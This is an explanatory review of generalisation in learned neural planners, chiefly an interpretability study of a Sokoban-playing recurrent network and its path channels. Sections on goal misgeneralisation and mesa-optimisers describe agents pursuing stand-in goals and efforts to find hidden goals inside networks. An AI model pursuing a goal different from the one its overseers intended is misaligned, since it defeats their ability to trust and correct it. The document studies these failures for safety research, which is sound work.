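# Generalisation of learned neural planners to rare or complex problems

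## What a learned planner is and how its generalisation is tested

A learned planner is a neural network trained, by trial and reward or by copying an expert, to pick actions that reach a distant goal. Researchers have built such networks for box-pushing puzzles, chess, Go, delivery problems, driving and robot arms. Older planning programs use rules written by a programmer and search through the possible consequences of each action. A learned planner replaces some or all of that search with computation inside the network. Training covers only a finite sample of problems, and a good score on that sample does not show how the network will perform on problems that are much bigger or just unusual. Generalisation is how well its skill carries over to such problems.

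### A planning problem in nine squares

In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares, but cannot pull them. One small puzzle is a three-by-three room with one box in the middle, the target in the top right corner, and the player just to the right of the box. A *state* is a full description of the situation. Here it consists of the player's square and the box's square, so there are 72 possible states. The *actions* are single steps up, down, left and right. The *goal* is any state with the box on the target. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions, and the shortest one that reaches the goal is down, left, up, left, up, right. The third action pushes the box against the top wall, and the sixth pushes it along that wall into the corner.

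Stepping left at the start makes the level unsolvable. It pushes the box against the left wall, and the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it back. Planning researchers call such a state a dead end.

Researchers commonly use Sokoban levels with four boxes on an eight-by-eight playing area, which allows up to about 38 million states. The game becomes hard for any method as boards grow. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), so it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

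Sokoban is a *domain*, a kind of problem with fixed rules. The nine-square room is an *instance*, one problem of that kind.

### Policies, values and search

A *policy* is a function that maps the current situation to the next action. In *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, Geffner and Bonet (2026) say that a policy solves a class of instances only if it solves every instance in the class. It must never lead into a dead end, run out of recommended actions before the goal, or get stuck in a loop. Most interesting classes are infinite, so testing cannot establish that a policy solves one, though a proof can for some simple policies.

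A *value function* estimates how good a situation or an action is, for example by estimating how many steps remain to the goal. In the nine-square room, the correct value is six at the start, five after the player steps down, and infinite after the push to the left. With a perfect value function, planning would be trivial, because the player could always choose the move that leads to the lowest value. *Greedy execution* does roughly the same with an imperfect network, always taking the action with the best estimated value.

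A *heuristic* is an estimate of the remaining cost, used to decide which options a search program examines first. A simple one is the number of squares between the box and the target. This is two at the start and three after the push to the left, which looks like a slight setback even though the level can no longer be solved. *Search* compensates for such errors by generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting one.

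There are two main ways to train the network. In *reinforcement learning*, it learns from the rewards it receives while playing many instances. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their Sokoban network 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and minus 1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. Their network outputs both a policy and a value. When an action leads to a better result than the value predicted, training makes that action more likely. In *imitation learning*, the network learns to reproduce the actions of an expert, which may be a person or a search program. It can learn from every step without first having to succeed by chance. However, it trains only on situations the expert reached, and small errors can lead it into situations outside that set.

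A trained network can act alone or guide a search program. Guez and colleagues tried both on their hardest Sokoban levels. A network alone solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of computing, while a smaller network guiding a tree search solved 94% in ten hours. The comparison is loose because the networks differed, but it illustrates the trade-off between solving more levels and using less computing time. A search program can drop a bad suggestion and try the next, which takes time, whereas a network acting alone may be unable to undo a bad move, such as pushing a box against a wall. *Coverage*, the share of test instances solved, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether a search program was used and how long it ran.

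### When does a network plan?

Many textbook definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead with a model of the world. Such a definition could exclude a network that had learned to copy a planning program almost perfectly, just because of how the network works internally. Guez and colleagues instead proposed to judge planning by behaviour, and named three properties to look for.

A planner should generalise across a huge number of layouts, too many to memorise. It should also learn from little data. To test this, a larger and a smaller network were trained on only 10,000 levels. The share of levels solved was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels for the larger network, and 33.5 points lower for the smaller one. Finally, a planner should make good use of extra thinking time. *Thinking steps* are extra rounds of computation on the same observation before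 the network acts. Adding a few at the start of a level raised the success rate.

These three criteria apply to any agent, whatever its design. The thinking-time test is probably the most informative, because only the amount of computation changes while the network and the observation stay the same. However, none of the criteria shows what the network computes, and a network with very good rules of thumb might partly meet the layout and data criteria.

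Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, objected that the behavioural account never made precise what planning inside a network means, and they proposed definitions based on the network's internal state. A plan is, as above, a sequence of future actions. A network has a *causally represented plan* if a simple model can read the future actions from the network's internal state with reasonable accuracy, and if altering that state changes the actions as the simple model predicts. Search, on their definition, also requires the network to form several partial or complete plans, evaluate each, and choose the best. A network could thus have a plan that drives its behaviour without searching, by drafting one plan and repairing it. The next section discusses whether the Sokoban network searches in this sense, which has turned out to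 be a hard question.

The simple model in this definition is a *probe*. It is usually linear, and researchers train it to read one piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. If *h* is the list of activations and *p* the probe's list of weights, the probe's score is the product *p·h*. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present. It does not show that the network uses it, and for that one needs a *causal intervention*. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to *h* that lifts the score to a chosen level α:

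*h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²*

They then let the network continue and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. The two tests can give very different results. A probe for the direction in which the player would leave each square reached an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed and false predictions), yet interventions with it had the intended effect in only 7% of cases. A probe for the direction of the boxes scored 86, with an average effect of 49%. Low effects need careful interpretation. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gap between boxes and player, and attributed it to their test not filtering out cases where the player was pushing a box, when the player's path doesn't matter.

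### Larger, harder, rare and adversarial problems

An instance is *out-of-distribution* if it differs from the training problems in some stated respect. It matters which respect this is, so four tests need separate names.

| Kind of instance | How it differs | Example in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | More objects, or longer plans | Seven boxes after training on four |
| Harder | Same size, but harder to solve | Four-box levels that earlier networks failed |
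| Rare | Unusual structure | One long corridor that winds back and forth |
| Adversarial | An opponent chose it to cause failure | The worst level among thousands of candidates |

Success on one kind of problem does not imply success on another, because the causes of failure differ. A network can fail on a large instance because information has too far to travel. Geffner and Bonet describe networks that pass information between neighbouring objects, one link per layer. In a domain where the player walks around a grid and collects rewards, these networks failed when the nearest reward was more links away than the network had layers, even though such instances are not difficult in the ordinary sense. In a hard instance of the usual size, information can travel as far as it needs to, but many plausible plans fail late. Difficulty also depends on the solver. Guez and colleagues obtained their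 harder levels by filtering out those that a trained network could already solve, so the remaining levels are hard for that sort of network but not necessarily for a person.

Whether an instance is rare depends on the training sample, not on how difficult the instance is. A rare instance may be small and easy, but training seldom included its structure and so did little to correct the network's mistakes on it. Adversarial tests examine worst-case performance. A network that solves 99.99% of instances still fails on one in ten thousand, and an opponent can defeat it by finding a single failing instance.

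### Why averages hide rare failures

A network's overall coverage can hide complete failure on a rare kind of problem. Suppose that 0.1% of test problems are of such a kind and that the network fails all of them but solves everything else. Its coverage is still 99.9%. A test set of 1,000 levels would contain one level of the rare kind on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. For a network with a coverage of about 99%, the sampling error on 1,000 levels is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the 0.1-point loss caused by failing every rare problem.

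Showing that a network rarely fails takes many trials. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* and *n* = 3/*p*, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. A tester therefore needs about 3/*p* trials with no failures to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. That means 3,000 trials for a rate of 0.1%, or 300 million miles without a crash for a rate of one crash per 100 million miles. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, or the result will not apply to them. When the tester already knows what the rare problems look like, collecting examples and reporting coverage on them separately takes far less effort.

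Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay standing. After roughly 300,000 training episodes, their typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule above, a tester would need some 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the training took.

The researchers got around this with an adversarial search. Partly trained versions of the agent fell much more often, and the researchers used those falls to train a second network to predict which starting poses are dangerous. They then drew 10,000 poses at a time and tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, this found a fall in 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. The method relies on weak and strong versions of an agent failing in related ways, and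 where they do not, it could miss the failures that matter. Finding one failure also does not show how common failures are. To estimate the rate, the researchers sampled risky poses more often and then corrected for the oversampling, which took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

### Planning well for the wrong goal

In the failures described so far, the network did not reach the goal. A network may also fail by competently pursuing something else, which is usually called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

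Researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a maze, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. These agents could still navigate the new levels, but they pursued the wrong goal. By contrast, an agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has a capability failure.

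Coverage cannot distinguish between the two, and it can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal. The follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and that the normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. That difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester therefore has to record where the agent went as well as whether it succeeded.

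More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over just the last fifth of the level learned to pursue them anywhere.

How much variety training needs depends on how often levels separate the intended goal from its stand-in. If few do, an agent that always pursues the stand-in loses very little average reward, and training may produce such an agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that this can happen and measured it in three grid worlds. When training levels were sampled at random, agents in two of the worlds kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals, while in the third 1% was enough. Using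 an adversary that favoured levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score usually lowered this threshold. The adversary did worse than random sampling in one case, where it had to estimate the best possible score and its estimates were poor.

It is difficult to predict which stand-in a network will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents through more than 100 different sequences of goals and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from early training also persisted after the agents had moved on to a new one, so an agent's latest training task does not fully predict what it will pursue in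 an unfamiliar maze.

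## How a Sokoban-playing network represents its plan

The Sokoban network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 is probably the learned planner whose inner workings researchers understand best. It learned from rewards alone, with no solved examples, no model of the game's rules and no search program. Researchers can nevertheless read from its activations where it will push each box, often dozens of moves ahead, and they have traced many of the steps by which its weights produce this plan. They still disagree about whether those steps amount to search.

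### The levels and the network

The levels come from Boxoban, a dataset that Guez and colleagues generated and released. Each level has four boxes in an eight-by-eight playing area, surrounded by a wall that makes the grid ten by ten. The 900,000 *unfiltered* training levels are the level generator's raw output. For the *medium* set, the researchers took a small network that solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, gave it ten attempts at each new level, and kept only the levels it failed every time. The 3,332 *hard* levels are ones that a larger network, trained on unfiltered and medium levels, also failed to solve.

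The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM carries a memory from step to step, laid out like the board. For every square, each layer holds two sets of 32 numbers, with similar contents. A *channel* is one of these numbers viewed across the whole board, which gives a sort of map of the level.

To update a square, the network combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using a small block of weights called a *kernel*. The same kernels apply everywhere, so the network can use a rule that works in one corner across the whole board. Information mostly travels one square per layer, though a shortcut also gives every square the average and maximum of each channel.

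The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a *tick*. After the last tick, a small ordinary network turns the contents of the memory into a choice of move and an estimate of future reward. The memory carries over to the next move. DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters. The 2019 paper lists 2.04 million, but the original team confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that some of the paper's counts were misprints.

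In 2019, DRC(3,3) scored higher on unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps than several networks with a planning method built into their structure.

| Network | Design | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Board-shaped memory, three runs per move | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network without memory | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network without memory | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures with a learned model | 84% |
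| LSTM(3,3) | Three runs per move, but a memory without board layout | 74% |
| ATreeC | Builds a small search tree inside the network | 57% |
| VIN | Imitates value iteration, a textbook planning method | 56% |

The most useful comparison is with the LSTM, which repeats its layers as the DRC does but compresses the board into a single list of numbers. Its solve rate was 25 percentage points lower. A memory shaped like the board seems to help more in this game than an architecture modelled on a planning algorithm. However, Guez and colleagues tuned the DRC on Sokoban, although they also tried about a hundred settings for VIN.

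Unfiltered levels are so easy that the best networks score almost the same on them. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and ResNet for two billion steps, and the DRC solved 99.3% of these levels and the ResNet 97.9%. On medium levels, the DRC solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%.

### Reading the plan with probes

A high score doesn't show that the network holds a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one inside a DRC(3,3) they had trained. They trained linear probes to predict two things about every square. The first is whether the player will later push a box off the square, and in which direction. The second is whether the player will later step onto the square, and from which side. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

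Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a given square. It had 160 weights, so it could compute little on its own. Probes given the raw picture of the level instead did far worse. Giving a probe the stored numbers for nine squares rather than one barely helped, so the network seems to store what will happen on a square at that square's position in memory.

When the answers are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly join into unbroken paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Several paths grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they met. Some also changed in sensible ways. In one level, the first path took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, the arrows followed a longer route. In another level, the paths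 for two boxes led to the same target until one switched to a different target. These are selected episodes in hand-made levels, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does so.

To test whether the arrows drive behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with the same choice for a box. Without edits, the network takes the short route. They then edited its memory, adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, and the box did so in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of the same strength, the figures were 28% to 34% for the player and 4% to 32% for boxes.

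At about the same time, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test on the hard Boxoban levels. They tried to change single moves in any situation, not just when the network had two good options. Their box-direction probe from the previous section (F1 score 86, average effect 49%) could read at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The 49% average includes many moves that would have ruined the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target lies elsewhere. The network tended not to make such pushes even after the edit. So the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without creating an obvious dead end. This best-case figure, 82.5%, measures how often the network can be steered in at least one alternative direction, while the average measures how often it can be steered in any given one. Some edits probably also failed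 because each changed only one square and left the old plan in place on all the others. When the edits stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan.

A network can hold a readable plan without planning well. The ResNet has no memory and recomputes its plan at every move, yet a probe on it reached an F1 score of 84.5, close to the DRC's. The ResNet solved far fewer of the medium levels than the DRC did.

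### Channels that store a direction for each square

The plan can be read directly from single channels, without a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found this by inspecting all 96 channels of the three layers by hand. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the player will push a box to the right from there.

Twenty channels hold future box moves in this way, ten hold the player's own moves, and 29 mix several directions. These 59 are called the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight hold just the next move and eight mainly mark the targets. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

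Having several channels for the same direction has at least two uses. Copies in different layers let the network extend a path by several squares per move, because each layer can add one. The channels also cover different stretches of time, with short-term channels covering roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels the moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channels hold the arrow for the first box and a long-term channel holds the arrow for the second, which moves into the short-term channels once the first push is over.

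Editing these channels steers the network better than editing along a probe's direction. On the best-case measure, editing the box channels scored 86.3%, compared with 82.5% for the probe, and editing the player channels scored 53.2%, compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### A plan for nine squares, worked by hand

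The nine-square room from the previous section shows how such a plan forms. The box is in the middle, the target is in the top right corner, and the player is to the right of the box. Two pushes can get the box to the target, either up and then right, or right and then up. The numbers below are invented and the rules are much simpler than the real ones, but the order of events follows the 2025 paper.

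First, kernels applied to the image of the level start paths from both the box and the target. On the box's square, they give each direction a value of 0.5, except up, which gets 0.6 because the real network's weights are also slightly uneven. Beside the target, they give a value of 1 to the two possible last pushes, "right" on the top middle square and "up" on the square below the target.

The real network then extends the paths with *plan extension kernels*, which copy a value to the neighbouring square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Some kernels continue a path in a straight line and others turn a corner. The straight ones have larger weights, so a path usually runs straight until something stops it. In the toy version, each direction on the box's square gains half the value stored on the square where that push would take the box. The value for up rises to 1.1 and the value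 for right rises to 1.0. Down and left stay at 0.5 because the squares they lead to have nothing stored on them.

Then the directions on the box's square compete. In the real network, short-term channels for different directions suppress one another wherever they overlap, and only the strongest remains active. Suppose that in each round, each direction's strength changes by the difference between it and its strongest rival, and a direction drops out if its strength falls below zero.

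| Direction on the box's square | Start | After growth | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Right | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | out |
| Down | 0.5 | 0.5 | out | | |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | out | | |

A lead of 0.1 is enough because it triples every round. The map now has "up" on the middle square and "right" on the top middle square, which together make a complete path for the box.

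The player also has to reach the squares from which it can push the box. The player channels copy the box's path, shifted to those squares, so they represent the player moving up from the bottom middle square and right from the top left one. Their own extension kernels add the steps in between, giving the full path of down, left, up, left, up, right. Other channels pick out the arrow on the player's current square, here "down", and spread it across the whole board, where the output layers read it. After the move, the new picture of the level cancels the arrow the player just followed.

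If the starting bias had favoured right, the toy network would have chosen the other path, which takes the player eight moves instead of six. The competition between paths does not measure their length. The real network usually picks short paths, apparently because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by writing two half-finished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one seven, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network kept the shorter one.

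### Backing out of a dead end

Adding a wall on the top middle square changes the value in the square above the box from 1 to −1, because walls produce negative values in the path channels. The value for up falls to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, while the value for right still reaches 1.0, so the box goes right and then up.

In a longer dead end, the negative value has to spread back to the last fork square by square. The network does this with the same extension kernels that spread positive values along a path. A path that has hit a wall weakens from the blocked end until another branch can replace it.

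The 2025 paper follows one such case on a twenty-by-twenty level. A path growing backward from the target reached a fork and continued straight, the direction the larger weights favour. It turned at one wall and then hit another. Negative values travelled back from the second wall, this branch weakened, and the other branch grew until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers flipped the negative values at the wall to positive, the first branch never faded and the network's final plan went through the wall.

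They repeated the flip across 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. It prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. In short-term channels, competition between directions also produces negative values, which probably explains some of the difference.

### How well the account holds up

If the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, erasing their stored values should hurt the network's performance. Taufeeque and colleagues erased these values and let the network recompute them from the current observation alone. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 of them, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.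 Group size therefore explains only part of the difference. The 10.5% drop is still large enough that some of what the network needs must lie outside the path channels.

The analysis also covered four more networks, trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight player channels in each. All four networks had extension kernels and competition between directions, although the competition was less clean in some. This is good evidence that the findings are not peculiar to the first network. However, the check was less thorough than the original analysis, and the automatic labels matched the hand-made ones only moderately well, with an F1 score of 73.7. All five networks also share the same architecture and play the same game.

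The account does not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. It also does not explain why moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses for no good reason.

### Is it search?

The previous section's definition of search requires the network to compare rival plans. Bush and colleagues think it does something close to this, which they describe as parallel search from both ends. Besides the changing arrows, they point to levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player needs later. The longer the corridor, the more thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of the levels, from none for two squares to three for fourteen. That fits a search moving back along the corridor, but it would also fit almost any process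 in which information moves one square at a time.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence, after looking for a place where the network scores rival plans and finding none. A probe on the whole board could predict the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but it did nearly as well from board-wide averages, so it was probably counting, indirectly, the squares the player still had to cross. Probes on single squares did worse and showed no sign of separate scores for separate plans. The researchers also found little relation between the number of thinking steps a level needs and the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search program. This is weak evidence, since a network that extends many paths at once could be searching even if the levels that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for A*.

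The 2025 findings fill part of this gap by showing that the network holds rival paths side by side and has a mechanism for choosing between them. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one within a couple of moves. When the researchers cut the kernels linking the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. The paper suggests that the earlier probes found no scores because the activation that stores a path also serves as its score. This activation rises with support from a target and falls when the path hits an obstacle.

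The score is crude because it ignores length and favours some directions over others. Arrows also compete only with others on the same square, and neither group has shown the network comparing one complete four-box solution with another. On this evidence, the network searches for workable routes, but it is still unproven that it searches in the stricter sense of comparing whole plans by their predicted results.

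A program that kept comparing outcomes would switch routes when a better one appeared. Bush and colleagues give five examples in which they removed a wall partway through a level, opening a shorter route. In two of them, the arrows did not change.

### A test subject for learned optimisation

Safety researchers became interested in this network because Hubinger and colleagues had warned in 2019 that training might produce what they called a *mesa-optimiser*, a system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and that its goal might differ from the one the reward was meant to teach. The CoinRun agent in the previous section pursued a wrong goal, but its developers could only discover this by moving the coin. If researchers could find the goal inside a network, they might catch the problem without having to guess which test would expose it.

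The Sokoban network is convenient to study because it is small, its weights are public, and a search program can compute the best solution to a level for comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) present it as proof that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment exist. They also identify a mismatch with the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, while the network's path channels carry no penalty for length. The mismatch does little harm here because short paths usually connect first.

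How convincing this is depends on whether the reader accepts the argument about search. Someone who expects an optimiser to compare whole plans will see the network as less of an optimiser than the paper claims. The mismatch is also mild, and the network's goal was never in much doubt. Using the same methods to detect an unsuspected harmful goal is still a hope.

The network has already been useful for testing interpretability tools, because researchers can check the tools' results against the path channels. The probes predicted the plan well but also gave weight to channels that do not drive it. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting activations into readable features. Every feature they could interpret was already visible in a single channel, and the autoencoder features for the player's next move had F1 scores averaging 5.9 points lower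 than those of the channels.

Sokoban makes all this easier than it would be elsewhere. Boxes and targets are visible, so there are obvious places to start a path from either end, and a push changes only neighbouring squares. The DRC's memory also has the shape of the board, so researchers knew where to look. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of similar representations in a simplified Pac-Man, another game on a grid. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, may learn a different algorithm.

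## The Sokoban network on harder, larger and unusual levels

The DRC's kernels apply the same path-building rules on every square, whatever the size of the board or the number of boxes. The network handles extra boxes well, but it gets stuck in long winding corridors that would give a person little trouble. Researchers have traced the corridor failure to weights that are too weak for long paths, and they fixed much of it without retraining.

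### More boxes on the same board

The mildest test keeps the ten-by-ten grid and adds boxes. Guez and colleagues trained their networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, the solve rate of DRC(3,3) dropped by 3.5% and stayed above 90%. The solve rate of DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer that runs once per move, fell by 18.5%, to below 80%. The solve rate of I2A, the older network that simulates possible futures, had fallen by 34% in the same setup.

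The path channels suggest why the larger network loses so little performance. Each box starts its own path, so a fifth box needs no new rule. But the extra box creates more crossings and blockages, and resolving them probably takes more rounds of competition between paths. DRC(3,3) has nine layers of computation per move to do this, while DRC(1,1) has one.

It is less clear that more boxes make a level harder. Pastukhov (2025), in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, trained a quite different agent, HalfWeg, on levels with four boxes and tested it on levels with one to nine. HalfWeg receives a starting state and a target state and proposes a landmark, a state roughly halfway between them. It then splits each half in the same way until the pieces are four moves long. Five rounds of splitting give a plan of up to 128 moves. Unlike the DRC, HalfWeg uses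 a game simulator, which plays out the first half of each plan before the agent plans the second.

A target state must include the player's final square, which nobody knows in advance. HalfWeg therefore makes one plan for each possible square, and the level counts as solved if any of these plans works.

| Boxes | Levels solved | Moves in the level generator's solution | Moves in HalfWeg's solution |
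|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 12.3 | 115.0 |
| 3 | 73.3% | 22.7 | 103.3 |
| 4 | 76.7% | 21.9 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 82.1% | 18.0 | 98.2 |
| 9 | 79.4% | 17.2 | 89.4 |

The solve rate hardly changes between three and nine boxes, but the generator's solutions get shorter as boxes are added, so the nine-box levels may well be easier than the three-box ones. All of these levels are also easier than the training levels. With the same procedure, HalfWeg solved only 46% of Boxoban test levels, and it needed up to 36,000 planning calls per level to reach 90.2%. It also failed on 6% of the one-box levels, whose known solutions average 12 moves. The results show that HalfWeg doesn't depend on seeing exactly four boxes, but they give much less evidence about whether it can handle the conflicts that extra boxes cause when space is tight.

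### Fewer training levels and harder test levels

DRC(3,3) also needs less variety in its training levels. In the first section's test with 10,000 training levels, its performance dropped far less on new levels than that of the smaller DRC(1,1), even though a larger network has more room to memorise. Guez and colleagues found the same advantage when they trained both networks to imitate an expert, so it does not come from reinforcement learning alone.

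With only 1,000 training levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on, so memorising solutions can hardly explain the result. Guez and colleagues think the problem is exploration. A network that learns from rewards has to solve a level now and then to improve, and a large training set contains enough easy levels to get it started.

For harder levels, the researchers trained directly on the medium set. DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per move, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but eventually solved more of the medium test levels, 94% against 91.5%. On the hard levels, the first section compared DRC(9,1) with a tree search guided by a DRC(1,1). The search solved about 470 more levels than the network. If the reported times cover the whole set, the network took about 0.9 seconds per level and the search 11 seconds, which amounts to more than a minute of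 extra computing for each additional level solved.

The network's score of 80% on the hard set should be interpreted cautiously, because the set consists of levels that one particular DRC(3,3) had failed. Since another network of the same family solved most of them, the first must have failed many of these levels because of its own quirks rather than limits of the design.

### Thinking steps

An early push can ruin a level before the network has finished its plan. Thinking steps, during which the network is made to stand still, delay that push. When Guez and colleagues forced their networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each medium level, the success rate rose by about 5%. A network whose memory was not laid out like the board did not improve. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a gain of 4.7% in *Interpreting learned search*, another version of their paper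 on path channels.

In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of extra thinking steps for their network peaked at about six steps and then levelled off or fell slightly. Levels that needed more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the extra steps led it to place the first three boxes later and the fourth earlier. It seems to have given up some quick rewards to keep the level solvable.

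In one medium level, for example, the network without thinking steps pushes one box a square to the right and then, while pushing a second box to a target, permanently blocks a third. With six thinking steps, it pushes the second box to a target first, which leaves room for the others.

The internal plan improves during the same steps. The unbroken paths detected by probes, which lead from the boxes, get longer, and the probes' predictions of future pushes become more accurate. Bush and colleagues found that, in the DRC they trained, internal plans and the ability to benefit from extra computation emerged together during training. This makes it more likely that the gain comes from better plans rather than a side effect of standing still.

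However, extra thinking steps sometimes made the network do worse. On one level, they led it to a solution with needless backtracking. It solved another level, from a human-made collection, with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

### Walking in circles

At the start of some levels, the network also gains time to compute by walking a few squares and returning to where it was, without moving any boxes. The researchers call this *pacing*. It could be a mistake, so they looked for evidence that it serves a purpose.

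If the network paces in cycles to gain computation, giving it extra thinking steps should make the pacing unnecessary. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by inserting as many thinking steps before each cycle as the cycle had moves, and 82% of the cycles disappeared. The plan also improves faster during cycles. The box probe's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, rose by 1.40 percentage points per step inside cycles, compared with 0.84 points at the same moments in levels without a cycle.

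The researchers also retrained the network with an added "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. Training favoured waiting a few steps before acting, as one would expect if the benefit of the extra computation outweighs the penalty for waiting.

The training rewards give a rough estimate of when pacing is worthwhile. Each move loses 0.1 points and finishing a level earns 10, so a cycle of six moves loses 0.6 points. To make up for that, the cycle must raise the chance of success by six percentage points, or somewhat more because training also discounts later rewards. The average gain from thinking steps is a little below that on medium levels and must be smaller still on easy ones. Pacing on every level would therefore probably lose points. It is worthwhile on levels where the first plan is poor, and the network does pace selectively.

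It is reasonable to call the pacing "deliberate" if that means training rewarded the behaviour for its effect. There is no sign of an explicit decision to stop and think. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31, compared with about 13 for always guessing "yes". About 18% of cycles remained even with the extra computation, so some of the pacing may be confusion.

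### Playing on larger boards

The network as trained cannot play on a larger board because its output layers only accept a ten by ten grid. They connect all 3,200 numbers stored on the grid, 32 for each of the 100 squares, to 256 units, using 819,200 weights, well over half of the network's total. The layers that build the plan can work on a grid of any size, because their kernels slide across it.

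Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output layers with a much simpler readout of 135 parameters and left the rest of the network unchanged. On every square, four linear probes estimate whether the next move is up, down, left or right. The readout then combines these estimates across the board, mostly by averaging, and picks the direction with the highest score. This works because some channels already spread information about the next move over the whole board.

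The researchers tried this modified network on levels that people had designed, many of them with more than four boxes.

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten squares in both dimensions | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| More than ten in one dimension | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| More than ten in both dimensions | 484 | 64 | 13% |

Another version of the paper gives lower counts (180, 30 and 59 solved) with the same downward trend. One of the largest levels the network solved measures 14 by 27 squares, almost four times the area of a training level. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a graph network trained on ten-by-ten levels that also generalised to other sizes.

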